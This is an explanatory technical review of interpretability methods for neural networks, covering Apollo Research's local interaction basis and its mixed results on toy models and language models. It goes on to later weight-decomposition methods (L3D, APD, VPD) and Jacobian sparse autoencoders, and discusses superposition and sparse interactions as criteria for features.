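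Removing many edges at once can require a separate forward pass for each feature in the next layer, because each feature may have lost a different set of inputs. Apollo Research sorts the edges by size, removes the smallest and uses a binary search to find the fewest edges that keep accuracy or loss within a chosen limit. The search usually takes 10 to 20 rounds.

The test works only if an edge's size is a good guide to its importance. The procedure removes the smallest edges first, but a thousand edges of size 0.01 can together matter more than one edge of size 1 if their contributions have the same sign. A basis can therefore do badly either because its interactions are dense or because its edge sizes are a poor ranking of their importance. Apollo Research also warns that removing edges can produce combinations of activations that never occur in the real model.

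The last step divides the graph into modules. The theory concerns how many features one would have to remove to disconnect two modules, but this is too expensive to calculate. Apollo Research instead uses the *Leiden algorithm*, a standard method for finding communities in networks. It gives each edge the weight

wᵢⱼ = log(Eᵢⱼ/ε),

where ε is the smallest edge that the model needs to keep a high accuracy. This follows the earlier argument that connection strengths add logarithmically.

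The algorithm then looks for the division that maximises

Q = (1/2m) · Σ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m),

where the sum covers pairs of features in the same module, kᵢ is the total weight of the edges at feature i, and m is the total weight of all edges. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the weight one would expect between two features if the edges were placed at random, so a high score means that modules have more internal connections than chance would give them.

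The score counts edges between modules rather than features. If one feature affects ten features in another module, the score counts ten connections, even though removing that one feature would disconnect the modules. Taking logarithms doesn't remove this difference. Apollo Research describes its search for modules as a first proof of concept.

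## What the local interaction basis found in toy models and language models

In May 2024 Apollo Research published tests of LIB on two kinds of toy network and two language models, with PCA as the baseline. LIB starts with PCA, so the comparison shows what its second rotation and rescaling add. Apollo Research called PCA a minimal baseline. Its subjective impression was that sparse autoencoders gave features that were easier to understand than LIB's.

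### Modular addition

The first task was to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers had already worked out how small transformers do this, so Apollo Research could check the features against a known algorithm. It trained five one-layer transformers from different random seeds on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and all five learned to answer the rest correctly.

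Such networks usually represent the two inputs x and y as waves and combine them into waves in x + y. They score each possible answer a by adding up terms of the form cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113) for several frequencies k. Every term peaks at the right answer, but with a single low frequency, neighbouring answers score almost as high. With k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. One of the five models relied mainly on the frequencies 49, 38 and 36. If these had equal weight, the same wrong answer would score about −1.85, compared with 3 for the right one.

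Each feature should therefore represent a single frequency, at least before the attention layer, where mixed frequencies would produce cross-terms that the algorithm can't use. The table shows how many of the top ten features in each of three layers have one wave that explains more than 90% of their variance.

| Basis | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
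| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

LIB's lead comes entirely from the seed 4 model. Without it, PCA is ahead by 63 to 61. Apollo Research concluded that LIB had no consistent advantage.

LIB was better than PCA at excluding directions that vary a lot but have no effect on later layers. Apollo Research inspected the first 25 features between the attention layer and the MLP in each model, looking for features with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. Over the five models, it counted 3 in the LIB basis and 14 in the PCA basis, though its list of individual PCA features has 15. In the last layer before the output, PCA had many irrelevant features and LIB had none. This result is less interesting because running PCA after the final matrix multiplication could fix the problem. There is no such simple fix between attention and the MLP, because the residual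 stream there seems to carry leftover information that the next layer ignores.

LIB's scaling also helps it in this count by shrinking the incoming edges of features that have little effect on the next layer, which lowers their ranking. The result is good evidence that LIB does the filtering it was designed to do, but not that the remaining features match the steps of the algorithm.

The evidence on interaction sparsity was mixed. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP it needed fewer in three models and more in two. In what appears to be a single model, the version that uses Jacobians to the output needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB. Both versions gave sparse graphs, since there are about 16,000 possible edges between two layers of 128 features.

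Apollo Research illustrated the method with a graph whose modules mostly separate the three main frequencies. It chose the model behind this graph because it was the simplest of the five, and it lowered the Leiden algorithm's resolution setting from 1 to 0.5, which favours larger modules. The modules in the other models were less clear, and Apollo Research concluded that its search for modules wasn't reliable. Bushnaq and colleagues are therefore too generous when they summarise LIB's toy-model results as "sparse, modular and interpretable".

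### Animals and vehicles

The second toy task was classifying images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Apollo Research trained five networks, each with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons, which classified 46.6% to 48.4% of the test images correctly. Logistic regression on the pixels gets about 41%, and a basic convolutional network can reach 87%. Apollo Research expected its networks to rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness.

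LIB's advantage in sparsity was more consistent here. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of all five networks to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In the network that Apollo Research examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, although 3,600 are possible between the two hidden layers.

The comparisons across a ReLU are a better test than the one between the last hidden layer and the outputs, where the result may be mathematically guaranteed. The outputs are a linear function of that layer's activations after the ReLU, and LIB turns linear layers into one-to-one connections. If the graph used those activations, ten edges would be enough for the ten outputs.

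It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from LIB's second rotation. The test removes the smallest edges first, and LIB's scaling, unlike PCA's, reflects how much the feature at the end of an edge affects the next layer. The size of LIB's edges can therefore be a better guide to which are safe to remove, even if the two bases have the same directions, as they did in the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1. Running the test on PCA's directions with LIB's scaling would separate the two effects.

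The CIFAR-10 graph had a path of thick edges running through all its layers, and the features on this path distinguished animals from vehicles. Apollo Research measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen animal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen vehicle. Adding up the network's output probabilities for each category gave an AUROC of 0.946 and an accuracy of 88.2%. The single direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932. (The paper describes CIFAR-10 as having five classes of each kind, but it has six kinds of animal and four of vehicle.)

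LIB's advantage over PCA is in the earlier layers, including the input pixels, where LIB put the distinction almost entirely in one direction and PCA spread it over several. The figure of 0.932 is from the final layer, where LIB's features are ordinary principal components, so it doesn't show this advantage.

The category label explained only 54% of the variance in this direction. The rest could be noise or could serve a second function, so Apollo Research replaced the feature's value on each image with the feature's average for the correct category. This raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

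This intervention gives the network part of the right answer, so the gain doesn't mean that LIB found a way to improve the classifier. If the network gets the class right only when it also gets the category right, it is correct on 47.6/88.2, or about 54%, of the images whose category it gets right. If it does equally well on the other images once their category is corrected, overall accuracy should rise to about 54%. The observed result is very close to this, which suggests that the direction does control the choice of category and that erasing its other variation did little harm. The estimate is rough, because images with the wrong category may be harder in other ways too.

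Apollo Research concludes that LIB's representations of toy models are more interpretable than PCA's. The main evidence for this is the animal–vehicle direction, since the modular addition test showed no consistent difference.

### GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M

In language models, the clearest features represented a token's position in the text. Apollo Research looked at the start of block 6 of GPT-2 small, where position explained about 97% of the variance in the first four LIB directions. The first direction marked the first token in the sequence, and the second changed steadily with position. The third and fourth oscillated with position, and together with the second they form a helix that other researchers had already noticed in GPT-2.

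The other directions were mostly hard to interpret. Feature 105 responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but moderate activations included examples that didn't fit. For feature 109, most of the strongest activations were on "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and others were on surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained the moderate activations. Of three more features chosen at random, two had no clear meaning. The third had its most negative values on words about watching, but this didn't explain its moderate or most positive values.

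These examples show why the strongest activations alone can be misleading: a few unusual documents can dominate them and make a direction look as if it has a simple meaning. Apollo Research suggested writing new prompts to test each interpretation, but didn't do so in this study. It found PCA's directions about as hard to interpret as those of the local interaction basis, so the second rotation hadn't improved interpretability.

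The interaction graph for block 6 was also mostly hard to interpret. Almost all edges across the normalisation layers connected one feature to one other, as expected. The exception was the feature that stores the variance, which depended most on the direction marking the first token. GPT-2 gives that token an unusually large activation vector, so it has a large effect on the variance. Across attention, the first two positional features had strong edges to most outputs, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. The remaining edges across attention and the MLP were relatively dense, and Apollo Research could make little sense of them.

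For the sparsity test, Apollo Research removed as many edges as it could while keeping the rise in cross-entropy loss below 0.1. This limit is loose, since it lets perplexity rise by about 10.5%. Apollo Research used it only to compare the two bases.

| | GPT-2 small | TinyStories-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 | 8 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 64 |
| Sequences used for the Jacobians | 500 | 50,000 |
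| Attention layers where LIB was sparser than PCA | Some early ones | All |
| MLP layers where LIB was sparser than PCA | Most | All |

In GPT-2, 80% to 95% of the edges could be removed in either basis. LIB allowed slightly more removals overall, but the differences were small and noisy. Many edges would still remain, because two layers of 768 features have 589,824 possible edges between them, and 5% to 20% of that is about 29,000 to 118,000. Apollo Research found no evidence of modules in either language model.

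The results for the normalisation layers were mixed and differed greatly between the two models. Apollo Research gave these results less weight because the layers are very sparse in both bases.

LIB's advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, but still modest. Apollo Research estimated that a similar improvement in GPT-2 might raise the proportion of removable edges from about 80% to 90%. That would halve the remaining edges, but Apollo didn't consider it enough to enable new kinds of interpretability work or a detailed search for modules. Apollo's online summary is more pessimistic than the paper, and describes the sparsity gain as slight for TinyStories and absent for GPT-2.

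### The assumption of a single basis

Apollo Research concluded that LIB hadn't achieved its goal on language models. It suspected that the mistake was assuming that a layer's features form a basis, and so that there are no more features than dimensions. The best guess in a reply to a reader, in the comments under its summary, was likewise that language models use sparse, overcomplete representations.

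An example with three features in a two-neuron layer shows how LIB fails under superposition. The features point at 120 degrees to each other, and exactly one is active on each input, each equally often and with a value of 1. The next and final layer has one ReLU unit for each feature, with incoming weights that point in that feature's direction. When a feature is active, its own unit has a preactivation of 1, and the other two have −½ and stay off. Each feature therefore affects only one unit, which makes three interactions in total.

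LIB can't find these features. The Gram matrices of the activations and the Jacobians are both half the identity matrix, so every rotation satisfies LIB's conditions equally well. Even the best choice of two perpendicular axes lines up with only one of the three features. The unit for that feature then depends on one axis and the other two units depend on both, which makes five interactions. More data wouldn't help, because the averages in this example are already exact.

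The positional features fit this explanation. Every token has a position, so these features are always active, which favors giving them directions of their own. Features that are rarely active can more easily share directions because they seldom interfere. Apollo Research mentions that a model might use both arrangements in different parts of its activation space. If so, a change of basis could recover the positional part and still scramble the rest.

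But the experiments don't establish that superposition was the cause. A sparse, readable basis may exist even though LIB didn't find one, because LIB can miss a sparse basis in a nonlinear network, as it did in the earlier example with two correlated activations. A method that searched directly for the rotation with the fewest important interactions could succeed. If it also failed, the case against a single basis would be stronger.

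### Other explanations for the failure

Apollo Research used 100 times as many sequences, and about 20 times as many tokens, to calculate the Jacobians for TinyStories as for GPT-2. GPT-2 also needs more data, because a symmetric 768-by-768 matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, compared with 2,080 for a 64-by-64 matrix. Errors in these entries matter most when two eigenvalues are close. If the true matrix is diagonal with eigenvalues 1.01 and 1, an error of 0.01 in the off-diagonal entries rotates the eigenvectors by about 32 degrees. With eigenvalues of 2 and 1, the same error rotates them by only 0.6 degrees.

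The shortage of samples may therefore have reduced LIB's advantage over PCA in GPT-2. The two models also differ in size, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. Running LIB on TinyStories with only 500 sequences would be a way to find out using little compute. Using 50,000 sequences for GPT-2 would take about 2,400 GPU-hours if compute grew in proportion to the number of sequences. However, a shortage of samples doesn't explain why LIB's features in TinyStories were no more interpretable than PCA's.

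The theory behind the method also relies on K-FAC's two independence assumptions, which Bushnaq and colleagues call strong. If the assumptions are wrong, the directions that LIB drops or scales down need not correspond to flat directions in weight space. LIB would still rank directions by their average first-order effect on the next layer, so this alone wouldn't make the features unreadable. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that doing without the assumptions might require an overcomplete basis, in which case the explanation based on failed assumptions would be closely related to the one based on superposition.

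Using the next layer instead of the output is a less likely cause, because Apollo Research got similar results with the output-based version on TinyStories and modular addition. It doesn't report testing that version on GPT-2.

Another possibility is that derivatives miss important interactions in attention, as a reader suggested in the comments on Apollo Research's summary. LIB's Jacobians measure only the effect of small changes. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 10. Softmax gives the first token 99.995% of the attention, and the derivative of this share with respect to the difference in scores is only about 0.00005, so a small change in the scores has almost no effect. Making the scores equal, however, would cut the share to 50%.

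According to the reply, this was probably not the problem, because averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline had given qualitatively similar results. The reply gives no figures for that experiment. Path averaging would detect the interaction in the example, since the average derivative as the difference grows from 0 to 10 is about 0.05, roughly a thousand times the derivative at the end. Another argument in the reply is that some insensitivity is real, because two features that interact only through a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit of information, though that bit may be very important.

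A weak baseline should be easy to beat, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the failure. That choice mainly weakens the positive results on toy models. For the language models, a comparison with randomly rotated activations would also be useful, to show whether removing 80% to 95% of the edges is unusual or just what the loose limit on the loss allows.

Sampling error and poor approximations may have hidden some improvement in sparsity, but superposition is the best single explanation for why most features were uninterpretable in both language models. LIB's developers made all these measurements, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure.

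### Degeneracy and superposition together

In another comment on Apollo Research's summary, a reader saw a tension between the theory, in which a network uses only some of its weight directions, and this diagnosis, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. The reader thought both could be true, but only if the network had a special and possibly fragile relationship to its data.

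The three-feature example shows how both can hold. Each of the three inputs activates exactly one ReLU unit, with activation 1. If each output equals the sum of the units' activations, adding 0.1 to all three output biases and subtracting 0.1 from every unit's output weights therefore leaves the outputs on these inputs unchanged. If an input activates one feature at half strength, its unit's activation is only ½, so the two changes no longer cancel.

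After LIB failed, some interpretability researchers still thought gradients could help find features. In the comments on the forum post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader notes that PCA on gradients recovers the direction that matters in one of the post's toy examples. A reply agrees that gradients contain information that activations lack, so the right analysis of them could in principle reveal a model's features. A separate reply, to another reader, argues that decomposing a model well very probably requires information about how the model computes. Apollo Research hoped to extend LIB to overcomplete sets of features. Later work has moved further from a basis for activations. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures interactions between subcomponents of a model's weights.

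## From one global basis to weight directions that matter only on some inputs

LIB averages its Jacobians over the whole dataset to find one set of axes that suits every input. After it failed on language models, some of the same researchers switched from looking for directions that are flat on all the data to looking for directions that are flat on one input and steep on another.

### Flatness on a single input

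Suppose a layer has two whitened activations, f₁ and f₂, and the network has one output. The output's Jacobian is (1, 1) on half the inputs and (1, 0) on the rest. The averaged Gram matrix of the Jacobians has diagonal entries 1 and ½ and off-diagonal entries ½. Its eigenvalues are 1.31 and 0.19, and this is how much the output changes for a unit step along each eigenvector:

| Direction | Inputs with Jacobian (1, 1) | Inputs with Jacobian (1, 0) |
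|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.53) | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| (0.53, −0.85) | −0.32 | 0.53 |

Both eigenvectors affect the output on every input. But every input also has a completely flat direction, (1, −1) for the first group and (0, 1) for the second. These directions don't show up in the average because neither is flat on all the data.

The features f₁ + f₂ and f₁ describe the network better. The output depends only on f₁ + f₂ when the Jacobian is (1, 1) and only on f₁ when it is (1, 0), so each input needs one interaction instead of two. These two features still form a basis, though their axes aren't perpendicular. If a third group of inputs had the Jacobian (0, 1), we would need f₂ as well. Three features in two dimensions are overcomplete, so no basis could then describe every input with one interaction.

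On a single input, one output has one gradient with respect to the weights, and every direction perpendicular to that gradient is flat to first order. In GPT-2 small, the 85 million non-embedding weights affect a prediction only through the 768 numbers that enter the final matrix, so at most 768 independent weight directions can change that prediction to first order. Flatness on one input is almost guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the network has separate mechanisms. A small set of directions that accounts for the gradients on many inputs would be better evidence.

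### Many small circuits in one set of weights

Bushnaq and Mendel (*Circuits in Superposition*, 2024) gave a theoretical reason to expect weight directions that matter only on some inputs. They described how to pack T small networks, each with n parameters, into one large network that can carry out all T tasks, as long as only k of them are active on any input. The large network needs about kTn parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors.

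Let each small network have a residual stream of width d and m neurons per layer, and let the large one have width D and M neurons per layer. The construction has three steps:

1. Assign each small network a random d-dimensional subspace of the large residual stream. The subspaces overlap slightly, so an active network leaks some noise into the others.
2. Represent each small neuron by about log M neurons of the large network, each of which also serves many other small networks.
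3. Recover a small neuron's value by averaging its copies, so that a few copies with the wrong value do little harm.

Leaked noise limits the number of small networks, because they have to tolerate it and it grows in proportion to √(kTmd·log M / MD). Ignoring the logarithm, there is room for about MD/(kmd) small networks, compared with M/m if each had its own neurons. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, 10 active networks and m = d = 10, the two figures are about 2,360 and 307. But log M is about 8, which cuts the first figure to 294, and the formula also omits constant factors, so the advantage is certain only for very wide networks.

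The original calculation was also wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors grow too fast. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) changed the construction to fix this, and *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the new version with hand-coded weights. According to a comment on that post, the construction works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. The small networks only need superposition if their combined width, Td, exceeds D. Both conditions can hold only if the residual stream is more than 250 times as wide as each small network. The commenter acknowledged that this left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

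The large network's parameter vector is a sum of T vectors, one for each small network. When a small network receives no input, changing its weights has almost no effect on the output, apart from the noise. Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that the T vectors might therefore be recoverable from the loss landscape. They also argued that parameter space has no superposition of its own, because a network can't carry out more distinct operations than it has parameters. A layer of GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions for its features, but the MLP that takes them as input has 4.7 million weights.

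They warned that real networks probably don't work exactly like this, and that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in a way that would make training more likely to produce such circuits.

### Decomposing gradients with L3D

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, tried to find these directions from gradients. They reasoned that a model with many flat directions on its full training data probably has more on any subset of that data. Their method, L3D, looks for a set of weight directions so that each input's gradient can be reconstructed from only a few of them.

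The behavioural loss is no use for this, because its gradient at the trained weights is zero on every input. L3D measures the distance to a different target. For each input xᵢ, it picks another input xᵣ at random and uses the network's output on xᵣ as a reference. The gradient is then

gᵢ = ∇_W D(f(xᵢ, W), f(xᵣ)),

where W is the weights and f(xᵣ) stays fixed. D is normalised squared error in the toy models and KL divergence in the real ones. By the chain rule, gᵢ has no component along any weight direction that is flat on xᵢ to first order.

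Chrisman and colleagues also considered a uniform output and the average output as references. They chose random outputs as the least biased option, although this makes the gradients noisier. All three seemed to work in early trials, which weren't rigorous.

L3D then learns two matrices. V_in converts a gradient into one coefficient for each direction, and V_out converts the coefficients back into a gradient. In between, L3D keeps only the largest 10% of the coefficients in a batch and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises

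‖g − V_out·top(V_in·g)‖ / ‖g‖,

where "top" stands for this selection. Chrisman and colleagues call each column of V_out a *subnetwork*, although it is a direction in weight space and not a group of neurons.

Storing a single direction would normally take as many numbers as the network has weights, so L3D restricts the directions to low rank. It uses a *Tucker decomposition*, which for a matrix means writing it as a product of three matrices, with a small core between two thin ones. For a 256-by-256 attention matrix with a 25-by-25 core, this reduces the count from 65,536 numbers to 13,425.

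Using the averaged Gram matrix of the gradients would again give PCA. Suppose an output is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and the activations (h₁, h₂) are (1, 1) on half the inputs and (1, 0) on the rest. The gradients with respect to the weights are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, 0), like the Jacobians in the earlier example. L3D can use these as its two directions and reconstruct each gradient from only one of them.

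In this example, moving the weights along (1, 1) also changes the output on the second group of inputs, by half as much as on the first. Only a move along (0, 1) would affect the first group alone. A direction that is good for reconstructing gradients is therefore not always good for editing the model, although the problem is smaller if the directions are nearly perpendicular.

### Results on toy models

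Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on small networks with sparse inputs, where they expected to find one circuit per input feature.

| Task | Directions | Reconstruction error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 5 features into 2 dimensions and restore them | 5, rank 1 | 19% | One direction per feature |
| Output 10 linear combinations of 10 features | 10, rank 1 | 6.4% | One direction per feature; the coefficients match the true ones with r² = 0.92 |
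| Square each of 5 numbers | 5, rank 2 | 32% | One direction per number |

They attribute the 19% error to interference between features that are active together. The 32% error probably comes largely from the selection rule, because with only five directions, keeping 10% of the coefficients leaves an average of half a direction per input. With three directions instead of five, L3D could represent only three of the five numbers.

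A fourth toy model had 30 features in six groups of five, and all the features in a group were active at the same time. Chrisman and colleagues allowed eight directions, and L3D used six of them, one per group. Without the two spare directions, training often got stuck.

They expected each group's circuit to have rank 5, but rank-1 directions represented the model almost as well. K-FAC's independence assumption may explain why. On each input, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of an activation vector and a gradient vector. If these two vectors are independent, the single direction that best fits many such products also has rank 1, whatever the rank of the circuit. The rank that L3D needs may therefore be weak evidence about the rank of the mechanism.

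Chrisman and colleagues also moved the weights along individual directions. In the first network, this mainly changed the outputs for the matching feature, and a large enough step switched off that feature's computation. In the squaring network, large steps began to affect other outputs, but much less than the intended one.

### Results on real models

They decomposed one attention block of a language model, TinyStories-8M, into 100 directions, using 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each. (The main text calls it block 7, but the appendix lists the weights of block 4.) The reconstruction error was 40%. To interpret a direction, they looked at the tokens where it had the largest effect on the prediction. One direction mostly affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank", and another the prediction of "a" after "Once upon". A third affected both "head" after "shook his" and "other" after "look at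 each". The third direction could be one mechanism for completing set phrases or two mechanisms that L3D failed to separate.

They also decomposed a block of MobileNetV3-Small, an image classifier. The reconstruction error was lower, at 23%, but the directions seemed harder to interpret, and 40% of them were never active.

These tests are preliminary. Chrisman and colleagues used little compute, chose the block, rank and number of directions more or less arbitrarily, and illustrated the results with their favourite examples. They did not score interpretability or compare their method with another.

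L3D also has limits that more compute wouldn't remove. A gradient describes only very small changes to the weights, so it can miss a mechanism whose effect appears only after a larger change. It is unclear whether a search for sparsely active circuits should include a circuit that is active on every input. Knowing which predictions a direction affects doesn't explain how the weights compute them.

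### Removing whole components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which came out a few months before L3D, used a stronger form of flatness. Its method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), writes a network's weights as a sum of components. In the paper's example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue along one direction in weight space, perhaps spread over several layers. On an input that needs this fact, changing the weights along that direction changes the output. On any other input, removing the component completely should be harmless, whereas L3D checks only that small steps are harmless.

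APD estimates which components matter on each input and trains those few to reproduce the network's output without the others. Braun and colleagues applied it only to toy models.

Removing all the unused components together is too weak a test, because a lookup table can pass it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example in which each training input has its own component that produces the right output by itself. One more component, which is never used, makes the components sum to the original weights.

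The successor method in that paper, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), therefore requires the output on each input to stay nearly constant when unused components are removed in any combination and to any degree. These removals form a box in weight space with one dimension for each unused component. The lookup table fails this requirement because restoring another input's component would change the output. An intermediate method tested random points in the box, and VPD also searches for the points where the output changes most.

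Requiring the model to pass this test at every point would be too strict. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add noise of +0.01 or −0.01 to an output. Together they typically shift the output by about 0.1, but removing only the negative ones leaves a shift of about 0.5. VPD limits how closely the search can tailor removals to a single input by making it use the same removals on many inputs.

By 2026, researchers had applied the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into rank-1 *subcomponents*. About 10,000 of these were ever important, and an average of 205 were in use per token. Keeping only the subcomponents in use on each token raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The search for harmful removals reached a KL divergence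 of 0.83 from the original predictions after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps, so the boxes still contain points where the model breaks down completely.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) paired every weight component with a feature of the model's activations and trained the components to reproduce the weight matrix's output directly. They dropped VPD's requirement that unused components be removable in any combination. They applied the method to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and compared it with VPD on one matrix from each of three models, GPT-2 small and two larger ones. To measure interpretability, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five text examples, four of which activated the same component.

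| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

These scores suggest that VPD won't work on large models without further changes. They don't contradict the more favourable scores that VPD's developers reported for their four-layer model, because Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, on single matrices.

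### Choices that remain

A decomposition can still depend on arbitrary features of the weights. L3D works with raw gradients, so rescaling a head's query and key matrices can change the result. If the key gradient becomes 100 times as large as the query gradient, L3D will reconstruct the keys and nearly ignore the queries.

VPD mostly avoids this problem. A change of basis between queries and keys turns any set of subcomponents into another set that gives the same outputs when the corresponding subcomponents are removed. Only one small penalty depends on the basis. It applies to the weights that the subcomponents leave out, so it is zero if they leave nothing out. APD lies in between, because its complexity penalty uses the singular values of individual matrices, which a change of basis can alter.

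Even without weight symmetries, a matrix has many decompositions. A linear layer that returns its two inputs unchanged can be split into one component for x₁ and one for x₂, or into one for their sum and one for their difference, and the weights are the same either way. If only one input is ever nonzero at a time, the first version has one active component and the second has two, so a penalty on the number of active components is lower for the first. The data then determine the choice. But if the inputs are equally spread over all directions, the penalty is the same for both versions and can't be used to choose between them.

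Other choices have less justification. VPD has an extra penalty on subcomponents that are often active, so two subcomponents that are each important on a quarter of the tokens incur a smaller penalty than one that is important on half of them. This helps separate unrelated mechanisms that happen to share a rank-1 matrix. Its developers arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and say they have no general measure of how simple a component is. Cao and colleagues use activations to narrow down the possible decompositions, but they then have to choose how many activation features to allow and how many may be active at once.

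The number of components VPD uses seems to be the least arbitrary part of its results. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when VPD's developers varied the number available from half to four times the original. By contrast, *transcoders*, which approximate MLPs with sparse features, used more features whenever they had more available.

The components VPD finds are less stable across random seeds. Its developers ran it with different seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents but far below the 1 of a perfect match. The two vectors that make up each subcomponent had similarities of 0.48 and 0.52, compared with 0.81 for the output directions of transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations.

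VPD's developers think there may be a space of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. Imperfect training could also explain why decompositions differ between seeds, and similarity scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations. It would help to know whether decompositions from different seeds predict the same effects of editing the weights.

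## Sparse interactions as a criterion for features after 2024

Researchers can decompose a layer's activations and weights exactly in many ways, so they need a criterion for choosing one. Apollo Research preferred coordinates with few interactions between features in neighbouring layers. The local interaction basis (LIB) failed on language models, but a different method might still succeed with the same criterion.

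### Why interactions should be sparse

An explanation of a network has to cover both what its features represent and how the network computes them. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares this to reading code. A Python function with 5 arguments can be easy to follow, but one with 32,000 would be nearly impossible to reason about, even if each argument were clear. In GPT-2 small, the edges remaining in LIB's graph would give each feature an average of about 38 to 154 inputs from the previous layer.

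Sparse interactions also shorten the description of a network. Suppose we describe the edges between two layers of 768 features, using 8 bits for the strength of each edge. A table of every possible edge takes about 4.7 million bits. If we list only the edges that exist, we also have to identify the two features each one joins, which takes about 19 more bits per edge. The list is shorter than the table if it has fewer than about 174,000 edges, or 29% of the possible total. A list of 1,000 edges would take about 27,000 bits.

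### Why a sparse graph can be a bad explanation

A graph can be sparse even if its features are not meaningful. LIB turns any deep linear network, even one with random weights, into chains of features that do not interact with each other. An overcomplete set of features could also give every training input its own feature in each layer. Each input would then need only one edge per layer, but the graph would explain no more than a list of inputs and outputs. Sparsity is therefore informative only if the number of features is limited, and it helps to compare the result with a random network.

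Measured sparsity also depends on conventions. Dividing the next layer's features by 10 makes every derivative ten times smaller, so fewer of them exceed a fixed threshold, although the network hasn't changed. Two attribution methods can rank the same edges differently, and the size of a circuit depends on how much performance it has to preserve. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) makes a similar argument in its title and treats a model's weight sparsity as one factor that can affect the conclusions.

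### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Standard sparse autoencoders make activations sparse, but nothing in their training encourages sparse connections between layers. Farnik and colleagues added this. For one MLP at a time, they trained one autoencoder on the MLP's inputs and another on its outputs. Each autoencoder keeps only its 32 largest features on each token. The training loss is

input error + output error + (λ/k²)·Σ|Jᵢⱼ|,

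where k = 32 and Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. For the same sum of squares, a few large derivatives incur a smaller penalty than many small ones.

With 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. But only the active features matter, which leaves 32² = 1,024 entries:

J = E·W₂·diag(φ′(z))·W₁·D.

D turns the active input features into an MLP input, W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, φ′(z) contains the slope of the nonlinearity at each neuron's preactivation z, and E turns the MLP's output into the active output features. On the small model Pythia-70m, training a pair of autoencoders with the penalty took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one standard autoencoder, so the penalty added only about 9% to the time needed to train two.

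The penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. In Pythia-410m, λ = 0.5 achieved this with only a slight increase in the model's loss when reconstructed activations replaced the real ones. In Pythia-160m, every measure of quality got worse once λ rose above 1. Almost all of the decline was in the autoencoder for the MLP's outputs, and Farnik and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

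They also checked whether the derivatives had merely become smaller. Halving every entry of the Jacobian would halve both the sum of the absolute values and the largest entry, whereas shrinking only the small entries would lower the sum and leave the largest entry unchanged. In Pythia-70m, the derivatives shrank slightly overall, but most of the change was an increase in sparsity. Rescaling the features can't produce this result, because the method fixes the length of the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction.

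Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers with random weights to see whether sparse interactions come from training. With both kinds of autoencoder, the Jacobians were sparser in the trained models, and the penalty made a larger difference in those models. This is useful evidence because, in earlier work they cite, features from standard autoencoders were about as interpretable in random transformers as in trained ones. However, they compared the models by counting derivatives above fixed thresholds, so a difference in the overall size of the derivatives between trained and random models could explain part of the result.

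Making the interactions sparser left the features about as interpretable as those of standard autoencoders. Farnik and colleagues scored interpretability by giving a language model a description of a feature and asking it which highlighted tokens activate the feature. They didn't use this score to measure whether the edges between features are understandable, and they describe interpreting pairs of features as a subtle problem. In one of the strongest pairs in Pythia-410m, both features were active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". An edge between two features this similar is easy to interpret but tells us little about what the MLP computes.

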